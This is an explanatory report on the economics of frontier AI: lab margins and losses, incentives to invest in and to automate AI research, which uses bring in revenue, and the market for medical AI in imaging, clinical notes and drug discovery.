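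Anthropic also said that it earned more than two dollars for every dollar it spent on computing infrastructure, but this was true only of the second quarter. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, puts the ratio at 2.08 for that quarter and 1.72 for the third in its profile *Anthropic*. Its figures imply about 1.40 for the first quarter and 1.82 for the half-year.

Even with the lowest margin, the results support Amodei's claim about individual models. In six months, Anthropic's models brought in at least $7.3 billion after serving costs, compared with the $4.1 billion it spent on research computing in all of 2025. The comparison is imperfect because some of those models date from 2026, but the gap is wide.

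The company as a whole also did much better than in his example. Revenue was fourteen times as high as a year earlier and the computing bill less than four times as high, so the operating loss, which had been $2.14 billion, shrank. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that Anthropic had at times wanted more computing than cloud providers would supply. Its results may have looked good partly because it couldn't spend as much as it wanted to.

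Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter came partly from expensive short-term computing and partly from $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges and stock-based pay, its operating margin was 15 percent, down from 19 percent (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

Contractual discounts and price cuts introduced with new models also reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. This fits what Zhang and colleagues observed on OpenRouter, where companies seldom changed the price of a model already on sale but offered more for the money with each new release. The price of a given level of capability fell by about 70 percent a year.

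### OpenAI's accounts

OpenAI's position was weaker in 2025, the last year for which detailed accounts have become public. Cape Fear Advisors cite leaked audited figures of $13.07 billion in revenue, $34 billion in costs and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. OpenAI spent about $2.60 for each dollar it took in, while Epoch AI's estimates imply about $2.16 for Anthropic. Nearly half of OpenAI's spending went to Microsoft, a supplier and shareholder.

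Zhang and colleagues checked whether each company's 2025 revenue, after serving costs, covered the value its models lost that year. Neither company's did, no matter how they divided development spending between single versions and lasting capability, except OpenAI's when they left out its spending on people who use its products for free. By August 2026 OpenAI's annualized revenue had passed $40 billion (Fortune, 2026), about three times its 2025 revenue, but sales alone can't show whether its models earn back what they cost.

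### What the company gains and what everyone gains

A lab decides how much to invest based on its own profit, which differs from the total benefit in two ways. Some of the profit comes from customers it takes from rivals, which economists call business stealing, so the rivals lose what the lab gains. Many users would also have paid more than the lab charges, and the lab earns nothing from that extra benefit. A lab invests too much if the profit it takes from rivals exceeds the extra benefit to users.

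Zhang and colleagues write the ratio of the two as

*B* / *U* = *λ* × *ϖ* × (1 − *s*₀ − *s*)

*B* is the profit taken from rivals and *U* is the uncharged benefit to users, both for a small improvement in capability. *λ* measures how sensitive buyers are to price, and *ϖ* is the profit margin, assumed to be the same for every company. The company's market share is *s*, and *s*₀ is the combined share of alternatives that earn the big labs no profit. In the model, these alternatives are open-weight models, while in the data they also include free tiers and many small models. The bracket is therefore the combined share of the company's commercial rivals. A ratio above 1 means too much investment.

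Price sensitivity and margins are connected, because a company whose customers care a lot about price can't charge much above cost. If each company sets the price that maximises its own profit, taking its rivals' prices as given, the margin is 1 / [*λ*(1 − *s*)]. Putting this into the formula removes both *λ* and *ϖ*:

*B* / *U* = (1 − *s*₀ − *s*) / (1 − *s*)

The ratio of commercial rivals' combined market share to the total share not held by the developer is always below 1 as long as somebody uses alternatives such as open-weight models. Some of a better model's new customers come from open-weight models, and these customers benefit without any commercial rival losing profit. In the market that Zhang and colleagues studied, three leading developers had about 27 percent each and the alternatives had 19 percent, so the ratio for each developer was 0.54 / 0.73, or about 0.74.

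Suppose three companies each have revenue of $100 million and keep $73 million of it as profit. One of them improves its model by a hundredth of a standard deviation, about four days' progress at the frontier. By the paper's estimates, its two rivals lose about $1.1 million of profit between them, while users gain about $1.5 million in value that they don't pay for. A small improvement is therefore worth 17 percent more to everyone combined than to the company that makes it, so the direct effect points to under-investment.

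This finding doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. Zhang and colleagues could not estimate *λ* precisely, and their estimates run from 0.69 to about 2, but the ratio stays between 0.15 and 0.89 across that range and the margins they observed. How rivals react is a bigger uncertainty, since the formula assumes that rivals stick to their plans. When Zhang and colleagues simulated a race in which companies choose how often to release models, they still found too few releases, though the simulation had a stable solution only for some release costs.

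The calculation also includes only companies' profits, buyers' gains and the cost of computing. If a more capable model helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers, the hospital's losses are left out. The result is good evidence that competition for customers does not by itself cause overspending, but it can't show that faster AI progress would make society better off. Some labs also don't have to pursue profit alone. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has a legal duty to balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and its stated public purpose, which it sets out in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

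### The prize of automating AI research

A lab can also profit from a better model by using it. If AI could do much of the work of AI research, a lab would make more progress per dollar and could release its next model sooner, which matters a great deal when a version loses half its share in twelve weeks. A model that is good at programming is valuable to the lab even before any customer pays for it.

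Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's October filing as saying that its core business plan is to have AI systems develop their own successors, which the company calls "closing the loop", and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Rijo reported that Anthropic added in November that it might "imminently" reach the threshold in its safety policy for a dramatic acceleration of progress due to AI.

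Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from 2026, gives the evidence from inside the company:

- As of May, its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.
- In a poll of 130 research staff in March, the median respondent estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.
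- In a standard test, Claude has to speed up the code that trains a small model. It managed a threefold speedup in May 2025 and a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.
- Claude agents worked on the problem of using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result, for about $18,000 of computing. Two human researchers had closed 23 percent in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

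Claude was weaker at deciding what to do next. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, and its best model proposed a better next step in 64 percent of them. When the researcher's own next step was good, the models proposed a better one only about 20 percent of the time.

Evidence from outside Anthropic points to the same weakness. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents compete to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was among the agents that beat the rest by a wide margin, but no agent found a fundamentally new method, and the winning ideas all resembled published ones. METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI systems can do, warns that reports of AI's contributions to AI research are biased towards successes.

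AI already does much of the labour of AI research but little of the inventing, so the speedup is limited, though still large. Suppose coding and running experiments take up 80 percent of a research team's time, and AI makes that part ten times faster. The team's work then takes 28 percent as long as before, so the team is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if that part took no time, the team could be at most five times as fast until AI also helped with the rest. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from incremental work of the kind Claude does well, but it has already found that people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

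It's less clear how much of the gain from automating its research a lab could keep. If rival labs automate theirs at the same time, they will all release better models faster, and most of the benefit may go to customers. A lab would profit most if a head start let it improve its models too quickly for rivals to catch up. But the prospect of such a lead can motivate spending long before anyone knows whether it is possible, because a lab that expects a rival to gain it first has a reason to invest even if it doubts its own chances.

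Epoch AI's GATE, an economic simulation from 2025, shows how large an investment such hopes could justify. In GATE, spending on computing lets AI take over more kinds of work, and the additional output pays for more computing. Automating most work is so valuable that the optimal investment in the simulation is far larger than what companies were spending at the time. This result depends heavily on the assumption that enough computing would eventually automate most work, and an investor who doubted that would spend much less. GATE also counts the gains to the whole economy, not only the part that labs could collect. If automation were worth $10 trillion and the labs could collect a tenth of it, they would have no commercial reason to spend more than $1 trillion on it.

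## Which uses bring in revenue, and do they decide which abilities are developed?

Programming is probably Anthropic's largest source of revenue, while OpenAI built its business on consumer subscriptions. AI also brings in a lot of revenue through older businesses such as search advertising, whose customers may not know or care that they are paying for it. Companies usually report revenue by product or division, so any breakdown by use relies on partial figures.

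| Use | Best available figure | Disclosed or estimated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Programming | Over $2.5 billion a year from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool | Disclosed for one product, with no total for the industry |
| Other office work | Under $75 a month per Claude Enterprise user who doesn't program | Disclosed average |
| Consumer subscriptions | Nearly $10 billion for OpenAI in 2025 | Estimated from an older share of revenue |
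| Advertising and recommendation | About $425 billion of advertising at Alphabet and Meta in 2024 | Disclosed, but without AI's contribution |
| Cloud rental | $58–92 billion at Amazon, Google and Microsoft in the first quarter of 2026 | Disclosed, except for Microsoft's part; includes work unrelated to AI |

Claude Code reached $1 billion in run-rate revenue within six months of its public launch in mid-2025, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, and later passed $2.5 billion. That $1 billion was about a ninth of Anthropic's total run rate at the end of 2025. Programming brings in more revenue than Claude Code alone accounts for, because rival coding tools such as Cursor also buy access to Claude. On the OpenRouter marketplace, programming accounts for half of the tokens that Zhang and colleagues could sort by use.

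Programmers also spend much more per person than other office workers. Claude Enterprise users who don't program average under $75 a month, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). At a software company that He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, developers averaged $856 a month on Claude Code in April 2026, more than eleven times as much. That company set no limit on use, so its spending was probably unusually high.

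The estimate for consumer subscriptions is the least certain. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in October 2024 that they made up about 75 percent of the company's business. If the share was the same in 2025, OpenAI took in nearly $10 billion from them that year. Anthropic depends on them much less, since most of its revenue comes from businesses that pay by use. Its subscriptions of every kind brought in at most $3.3 billion in the first half of 2026.

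Advertising and recommendation are the oldest large commercial use of AI, and the hardest to put a figure on. Alphabet and Meta would sell plenty of advertising without the latest models, and neither reports how much those models add. S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) cites Amazon's claim that shoppers who use its AI assistant, Rufus, are 60 percent more likely to complete a purchase, but shoppers who ask for help are often about to buy something anyway. These uses may still account for a lot of hardware, since Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier labs.

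The cloud figures come from *Microsoft, Meta, and Google just announced billions more in AI spending* (Gerut, 2026). Amazon's cloud business took in $37.6 billion and Google's took in $20 billion. Microsoft doesn't publish revenue for Azure, its cloud service, but the division that contains Azure took in $34.7 billion, so Azure's revenue can't be higher than that. Some of this money comes from AI labs, so it overlaps with the other rows of the table.

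### Wages as a market

OpenAI's 2018 charter defined artificial general intelligence as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A company that built such systems would compete for the money that employers now spend on wages. When it launched in 2025, Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all jobs, estimated that wages total about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. The worldwide figure is roughly half the value of everything the world produces, which makes wages the largest cost that AI might reduce.

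A rough calculation gets from wages to possible revenue in four steps:

1. Workers worldwide earn $60 trillion a year.
2. Suppose a third of this pays for work that people do at a computer. That is $20 trillion.
3. Suppose AI can do a quarter of that work, worth $5 trillion in wages.
4. Suppose AI companies charge 20 cents for work that used to cost a dollar. They would earn $1 trillion a year.

Only the first number is an estimate of something anyone has measured. If the other three were half as large, the answer would be $125 billion. That is not much more than the roughly $100 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic together were already earning in July 2026, according to *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026).

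The price in the last step is especially doubtful, because competition between AI companies can push the price of work far below the wage a person would earn for it. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that OpenRouter's users paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimization (getting web pages to rank higher in search results) and $0.16 for legal work. Lawyers usually earn more than search marketers, so wages are a poor guide to what people pay for AI.

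The third step assumes that employers can split a job into separate tasks. If AI does a quarter of an accountant's tasks, the firm still needs the accountant, and may get more accounting done without saving any wages. Wages could also fall as AI spreads, which would make people cheaper to keep. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out work that nobody pays for today because human labour costs too much, and that could be a large market.

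### When lower prices raise spending

If AI companies charged 10 cents on the dollar instead of 20, they would earn half as much from the same work, but customers might give them more of it. Price elasticity measures this response. It is the percentage change in the quantity that people buy when the price rises by 1 percent, so it is normally negative. Suppose buyers order 100 tasks at $10 each, and the price then halves:

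- With an elasticity of −0.7, they order about 162 tasks, and total spending falls from $1,000 to about $810.
- With an elasticity of −1.5, they order about 283 tasks, and total spending rises to about $1,410.

The dividing line is an elasticity of −1. If the price fell because each task now takes half as much computing, the same line determines whether total computing falls or rises. Economists call such a rise the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would make Britain burn more coal.

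Demirer and colleagues estimated a price elasticity of demand of −1.11 by comparing companies that sell access to the same open-weight model at different prices, which removes differences in model quality. But it is much easier to switch between sellers of the same model than to find new uses for AI, so they expected demand in the whole market to respond less to price and doubted that a Jevons effect operated in the short run. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper sellers automatically, so part of the measured response may not reflect buyers' decisions.

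Zhang and colleagues compared different model versions and estimated a price elasticity of demand of about −0.7 for the median one. This is probably too close to zero, because expensive models may be better in ways that benchmarks miss, and a company facing an elasticity of −0.7 could increase its profit by raising its price. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, also found that overall demand responds weakly to price, though some very cheap and fast models came to be used for many more tasks.

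These elasticities explain only a small part of the growth in use. OpenRouter's traffic grew nearly 14,000-fold, from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. Over the same period, the price of a given level of capability fell about 27-fold, which at an elasticity of −1.1 would have increased use only about 38-fold. The rest must come from other causes, such as better models, programs that use far more tokens per job and the growth of OpenRouter itself. The long-run elasticity may also be larger than anyone has measured, because firms take time to find uses for something that has become cheap.

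Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compared the growth in token use with the growth in capacity. It estimated how many tokens Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which provide roughly 40 percent of the world's AI computing power, could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model. Their capacity ranged from 500 million tokens a second for very long requests to 20 billion for short ones, and was growing 3.4-fold a year. Google's token count and an estimate for all providers were both growing about tenfold a year. If these trends continued, demand would roughly triple relative to capacity every year.

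The two rates don't measure quite the same thing, because the capacity figure is for a model of fixed size, while the token counts include an unknown number of tokens from small, cheap models. Some of the growth also came from buyers responding to lower prices. Epoch AI expected a shortage to make large models more expensive. Anthropic had already reduced its customers' usage limits at busy times, and in the third quarter it paid heavily for short-term compute. But in October it reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had cut customers' cost per task by 40 percent compared with Opus 5.

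### Acemoglu's theory of directed technical change

Revenue could make AI improve faster without affecting which abilities improve. The economist Daron Acemoglu worked out when profit does steer invention in *Directed Technical Change* (2002). In his model, inventors choose between making machines for two groups of workers, for example *H* skilled workers and *L* unskilled ones. The relative return is

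return from inventing for *H* / return from inventing for *L* = (*p*ₕ / *p*ₗ)^(1/*β*) × (*H* / *L*)

Here *p*ₕ and *p*ₗ are the prices of what each group produces, and *β* is workers' share of the income from production. The first factor is the price effect, which favours the scarcer group because an invention earns more if it helps make something expensive. The second is the market-size effect, which favours the larger group because an invention earns more if more people can use it.

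The outcome depends on *σ*, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one group of workers can replace the other. Once prices have adjusted, the return on inventing for skilled workers, relative to inventing for unskilled workers, is proportional to (*H* / *L*)^((*σ*−1)/*σ*), where *H* and *L* are the numbers of skilled and unskilled workers. With four skilled workers for every unskilled one and everything else equal, inventing for skilled workers pays twice as well as inventing for unskilled workers if *σ* is 2. If *σ* is 0.5, it pays a quarter as well, because the scarce unskilled workers' output has become so expensive.

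Machines in this model make workers more productive, but AI may also replace them. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo added that possibility in *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018). High wages make automation profitable, but automation reduces the demand for labour, which holds wages down. This weakens the incentive to automate further, so in principle the economy can correct itself.

*The Wrong Kind of AI?* (2019) argues that companies were putting too much effort into automation and too little into creating new tasks for people, partly because large technology firms had built their businesses around automation and partly because the United States taxes labour more heavily than equipment and software. Suppose a worker earns $50,000 and software could do the job for $55,000. Without taxes, the firm keeps the worker. If a 25 percent tax on wages raises the cost of the worker to $62,500 and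 software is untaxed, the firm buys the software, even though it costs more than the worker before tax.

### The Turing Trap

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson made a related argument in *The Turing Trap* (2022), named after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether it can pass for a human. A machine that imitates people can replace them, and workers who are easy to replace lose bargaining power. Wealth and political influence then go to whoever controls the machines. Brynjolfsson calls this a trap because everyone else has little power to change it. If machines instead help people do things they couldn't do before, the people remain necessary and can insist on a share of the gains.

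Brynjolfsson thought several groups favour imitating humans more than they should. Researchers like human performance as a target because it is easy to understand, and managers find it simpler to put a machine into an existing process than to redesign the process. He also thought imitation was the less valuable goal, because automating every job in ancient Greece would have given the Greeks a lot of free time but no antibiotics or aeroplanes.

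Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb replied in *Do we want less automation?* (2023) that automating one person's work can assist someone else. Satellite navigation replaced a skill that London taxi drivers had spent years learning, which allowed many more people to drive for a living. A study by He and colleagues found something similar among programmers. Adopting AI tools raised managers' output of code by about 86 percent, compared with 27 to 42 percent for engineers, apparently because managers who had written little code could now contribute.

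If this reply is right, it is hard for a government or a lab to favour assistance over automation, since the same model does both. The reply doesn't resolve Brynjolfsson's worry about power, though, because the taxi drivers did lose their advantage.

### Did revenue teach models to program?

Acemoglu's theory fits programming well, because programmers are both numerous (about 30 million worldwide, by one estimate that Epoch AI uses) and expensive. But programming also has a technical advantage over tasks such as writing business plans, because computers can check the results within seconds. A lab can have a model write millions of programs, run each one against tests and reward the model when they pass.

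With coding, the ability came before the market. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), OpenAI researchers reported that GPT-3 could write simple programs although nobody had specifically trained it to. They then trained a version called Codex on public code. It solved 28.8 percent of a set of 164 programming problems, while GPT-3 solved none. In 2022 GitHub, which Microsoft owns, began selling the general public a programming assistant that ran on Codex. The researchers were following up an unexpected technical result, though they may well have hoped for sales too.

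Mathematics is a useful comparison with programming because computers can check many answers in both, but few customers pay for mathematics. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind nevertheless reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Mathematics should have fallen behind if revenue were the main influence on which abilities are developed. Some of the models' mathematical ability may have come from training that labs paid for to improve programming, but demand for mathematics still doesn't easily explain it.

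Revenue seems to have had more influence on which abilities labs developed once they began earning it. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers on OpenRouter chose more capable models than any other group of users and quickly adopted each new version of Claude that was good at programming. Translators mostly used cheap, less capable models. A lab could therefore expect new customers if it improved its model's programming, but few if it improved translation. In August 2025 xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a model specifically for programming, which took the lead among programmers on OpenRouter.

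Programming probably improved early because its answers can be checked. Revenue may help explain why labs then invested so much in it, but labs also want models that can program to speed up their own research. A better test of Acemoglu's theory would be an ability that is valuable but hard to check, such as running a large project for a year. If labs pursued it for the revenue and it improved as fast as programming has, that would be much stronger evidence for the theory.

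### What buyers of programming tools gain

Revenue from AI programming tools will last only if the tools are worth what they cost. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the technology chief told developers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests (code changes submitted for review). Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, which met the target.

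AI wasn't responsible for all of that. He et al. compared developers who used AI with coworkers who didn't use it in the same month, and estimated that AI had increased output 1.46-fold. Two other methods gave average gains of only 14 and 18 percent, neither statistically significant at the usual level, though these methods probably understate a benefit that grows with use. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and the lightest gained nothing, but more productive people may simply use AI more.

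If the 1.46-fold estimate is right, AI accounted for about 14 of the 44.3 changes, so the $856 monthly bill comes to about $61 per extra change. If employing a developer costs $15,000 a month (an invented figure), each change cost about $700 before AI. The tools would then be good value even if the extra changes were worth much less than the old ones.

The $61 doesn't include the time spent reviewing the extra code. The number of changes per reviewer doubled, and the share that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent as AI reviewers took over much of the checking. Developers didn't later reverse a larger share of changes, which is reassuring, although some faults take longer than a few months to show up.

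AI users' advantage over non-users also didn't clearly grow after any of three major model releases. Few developers were still working without AI by then, so the study could easily have missed an effect. But if experience with the tools matters more than the latest model, buyers may be paying for improvements they can't yet use.

Earlier tools had smaller effects. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three randomized trials with 4,867 developers and found that an assistant that suggests the next piece of code increased completed tasks by 26 percent. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared generations of tools using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. Code-suggestion assistants increased coding activity by 40 percent. The total gain rose to 140 percent with interactive agents and 180 percent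 with agents that work on their own.

Much less of this reached users. Developers using AI started 50 percent more projects but published only 30 percent more releases, according to MIT Sloan, probably because people still have to decide what to build, review it and prepare it for release. The study puts the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, which means that each is a poor replacement for the other. In a simple model that uses this elasticity and gives the two equal weight, increasing the AI part by 180 percent raises output by 24 percent. Even unlimited AI would raise it by only 26 percent unless people also did more.

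The same study found a moderate increase in new apps across four app marketplaces but no increase in total usage. If people don't use more software, companies that buy AI to write it can't all earn the money back through extra sales. Many of them would have to employ fewer programmers, or pay them less, to cover the cost.

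## How much does medicine add to the demand for AI?

Medicine accounts for only a few percent of what businesses spend on AI, even though healthcare makes up about a fifth of the American economy. *The State of AI in Healthcare* (Menlo Ventures, 2025) estimated that US healthcare organizations spent $1.4 billion on AI in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2024. *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern et al., 2025), also from Menlo, put all business spending on generative AI at $37 billion. Healthcare's share was therefore about 4 percent, or somewhat more if the $37 billion includes spending outside the US. Menlo invests in AI companies, including Anthropic, so it has no obvious reason to understate the market.

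Medicine contains at least three markets for AI, each with different buyers:

| Market | Who pays | What they hope to gain | Money | Compared with AI as a whole |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading images | Hospitals and screening programmes | Radiologists' time, earlier diagnosis | No direct figure; at most about $150 million of Menlo's 2025 total | 0.4% of business spending |
| Writing up consultations | Hospitals and clinics | Doctors' time, higher bills | $600 million in 2025 | 1.6% of business spending |
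| Finding drugs | Investors and drug companies | A better chance of an approved drug | $9.1 billion of venture funding in the first half of 2026, including biotech companies that don't use AI | 2.3% of private investment in AI companies |

The imaging figure is Menlo's total minus the uses Menlo lists separately. It could be too low, because Menlo concentrates on generative AI and may have left out older image-reading software. The drug figure comes from BioPharma Dive (2026), which tracks only companies backed by 26 investment firms, so it isn't a complete count.

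### Reading mammograms

The best evidence that AI helps doctors read images comes from breast screening and colonoscopy, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the full results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to screening with AI. The AI sorted the scans by whether they needed one radiologist or two, and helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

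Screening with AI caught 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it. In both groups, 1.5 percent of women without cancer had a false alarm. The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next scheduled one. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a 12 percent fall that could easily have been due to chance. The trial was designed to show that AI was not much worse on this measure, and it did. The plausible range ran from 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more, just within the researchers' limit of a 20 percent increase.

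An earlier analysis of the same trial found that AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. This is the easiest result for a hospital to turn into money. Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women a year, each screening is read twice, and each reading costs $5 (an invented figure). A 44 percent cut saves 88,000 readings, or $440,000, so the programme could pay up to $4.40 per woman for the software. At that price, 100 million screenings a year would bring in $440 million, less than three days of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

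Finding more cancers is worth far more to the women screened, but the hospital doesn't necessarily earn anything from it. A public health service that pays for both screening and treatment may save money later if it catches tumours while they are small. An American hospital that charges for each scan would mostly be saving money for an insurer. The hospital also has less labour to save, since usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram in the United States.

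### Writing notes and bills

Ambient scribes are programs that listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. Doctors spend about an hour on notes for every five hours with patients, according to Menlo Ventures, so they have a clear reason to use a scribe. Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, has introduced one made by the start-up Abridge in 40 hospitals and more than 600 medical offices.

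It's less clear that scribes save much time. PHTI (2025), an institute that evaluates health technology, found limited evidence that they did. It also expected them to help doctors bill for more complex and expensive care, which could raise healthcare costs even if every bill were accurate.

A scribe can therefore pay for itself even if it saves the doctor no time. Suppose a doctor sees 3,000 patients a year, and fuller notes justify charging $40 more for one visit in twenty. The clinic earns an extra $6,000, which the insurer pays. If the scribe costs $3,000, the clinic still comes out ahead. Menlo found another $450 million of spending on AI for coding and billing, which is more directly meant to raise revenue. Insurers told Menlo that they were considering more audits and AI systems of their own in response. Some of the demand for medical AI may thus come from healthcare providers and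 insurers buying software to use against each other.

AI scribes also need little computing. Americans make roughly a billion visits to doctors' offices a year. If AI wrote up all of them, using 20,000 tokens for each, it would process 20 trillion tokens a year. OpenRouter alone handled more than that in a day in October 2026. Speech recognition would add to the total, but programming agents would still use far more.

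Large health systems told Menlo that 35 percent of their clinicians used AI scribes and that they expected the share to reach only 40 percent in three years. They were also as likely to switch suppliers as to stay. Investors seem more optimistic. PitchBook (2025) found that companies offering AI scribes raised $1.6 billion in 2025, more than twice what customers spent on scribes that year.

### What a better chance of success is worth

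Drug companies have a much larger potential gain. Developing a drug takes 10 to 15 years and more than $2 billion, and over 90 percent of candidates fail in clinical trials, according to Sina's *13家AI药企，半年吸金超百亿* (2026), a Chinese article about AI drug companies. The expected value of a candidate about to enter trials is

expected value = *p* × *W* − *C*

where *p* is its chance of approval, *W* is what an approved drug would be worth and *C* is the expected cost of the trials. In an invented example, *W* is $2.5 billion and *C* is $200 million:

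- With a 10 percent chance of approval, the candidate is worth $250 million − $200 million = $50 million.
- With a 12 percent chance, it is worth $300 million − $200 million = $100 million.
- With a 10 percent chance but a start one year earlier, it is worth about $55 million, if the company values money a year sooner at 10 percent more.

Two extra percentage points double the candidate's value, while a year's head start adds only a tenth. Yet most of the evidence for AI so far concerns speed. Insilico Medicine (2026), a company that designs drugs with AI, says it takes an average of 12 to 18 months to choose a candidate for further testing, compared with the usual two and a half to four years.

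A buyer would also struggle to check whether AI had raised the chance of success from 10 to 12 percent. A reliable comparison would need nearly 4,000 candidates designed with AI and as many designed without it. Insilico has nominated 31 candidates. Investors in AI drug discovery will therefore have to rely for years on theory and a few prominent trials.

### AI-designed drugs in trials

The best-documented candidate is Insilico's rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and often kills within a few years. AI helped to choose the protein that the drug blocks and to design the molecule. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a 12-week trial with 71 patients. By the end, the 18 patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air than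 at the start, while the 17 on a placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less.

Those groups are very small. The 95 percent confidence intervals were 10.9 to 185.9 millilitres for the drug and −116.1 to 75.6 for the placebo. A rough calculation from these intervals puts the difference just short of statistical significance. The trial was mainly meant to check safety. Side effects were about as common with the drug as with the placebo, although liver problems and diarrhoea led some patients to stop treatment.

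In July 2026, Insilico started a phase 3 trial, the large test that normally comes before approval, and it announced the first dose in September. It plans to treat 320 patients for a year. Drug Discovery News reported that even if the drug works, the two existing treatments would be hard to displace because they were about to lose patent protection and become cheaper.

Takeda's psoriasis pill zasocitinib is closer to the market. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports that it completely cleared the skin of 35 percent of patients after 16 weeks, compared with 14 percent for a rival pill. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is due to decide whether to approve it in mid-March 2027, and some analysts predict sales of up to $5 billion a year. But it's debatable whether this is an AI drug, because its inventors relied heavily on physics simulations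 as well as machine learning, and it blocks a protein that the rival pill already targeted.

The best-funded company, Isomorphic Labs, has not yet tested a drug in people. Alphabet founded it to build on DeepMind's protein-structure model AlphaFold. The company raised $5 billion in November 2026 and described its results as preclinical (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). This funding brought its total to $7.7 billion in three rounds, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). The round was larger than the $3 billion that Altos Labs raised in 2022, which BioSpace had called the largest biotech round ever.

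Other companies raise much less. New Market Pitch's *All the fundraising deals in the AI in drug discovery market* (2026) counted $3.1 billion in 38 rounds between early 2025 and early 2026, including $787 million for Earendil Labs and an earlier $600 million for Isomorphic. Even Isomorphic has raised little compared with general AI companies. In May 2026 alone, Anthropic raised more than eight times Isomorphic's total.

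### What holds buyers back

Software that makes a diagnosis generally needs approval from a regulator. AI scribes mostly avoid this because they only draft notes for a doctor to check, which helps explain why hospitals bought them so quickly. Hospitals also told Menlo that they approve tools faster if the tools don't deal directly with patients.

Approval of medical software doesn't guarantee that insurers will pay for it. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, pays hospitals a fixed sum for most inpatient stays, depending mainly on the diagnosis. A hospital that uses software to read scans therefore usually gets no extra payment for it, so the software has to save labour or shorten stays to cover its cost. Medicare can grant a temporary supplement, and in 2020 it began paying up to $1,040 per patient for Viz.ai's software, which looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. These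 supplements normally last only two or three years.

Liability limits how much labour a hospital can save. In the Swedish trial, at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. Removing that last radiologist would save much more money, but somebody would have to take responsibility for the cancers the software missed. As long as doctors bear that responsibility, hospitals have to keep paying for their time.

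Medical data also vary from place to place. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 past scans from Britain's National Health Service. The researchers calculated that using it as the second reader would have cut reading time by 32 percent. They then ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect care, and had to reset the threshold for flagging a possible cancer because the new scans differed so much from the old ones. A seller that has to reset the threshold at every hospital can't expand as cheaply as most software companies.

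### Does medicine pay for general AI?

AI companies received 46 percent of the $46.8 billion invested in healthcare in 2025, or about $21.5 billion, according to Healthcare Innovation's *AI Dominates Healthcare Investment in 2025* (2026). But total healthcare investment fell by 12 percent that year, so some of this money would probably have gone to other healthcare companies otherwise. The AI companies also spend much of it on laboratories, trials and sales staff, and that part doesn't reach the companies that build general models.

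In Isomorphic's case, the money seems to flow from technology into medicine. Ben Zercher, an analyst at PitchBook, told BioSpace that such funding rounds "give tech capital a place to go in biotech".

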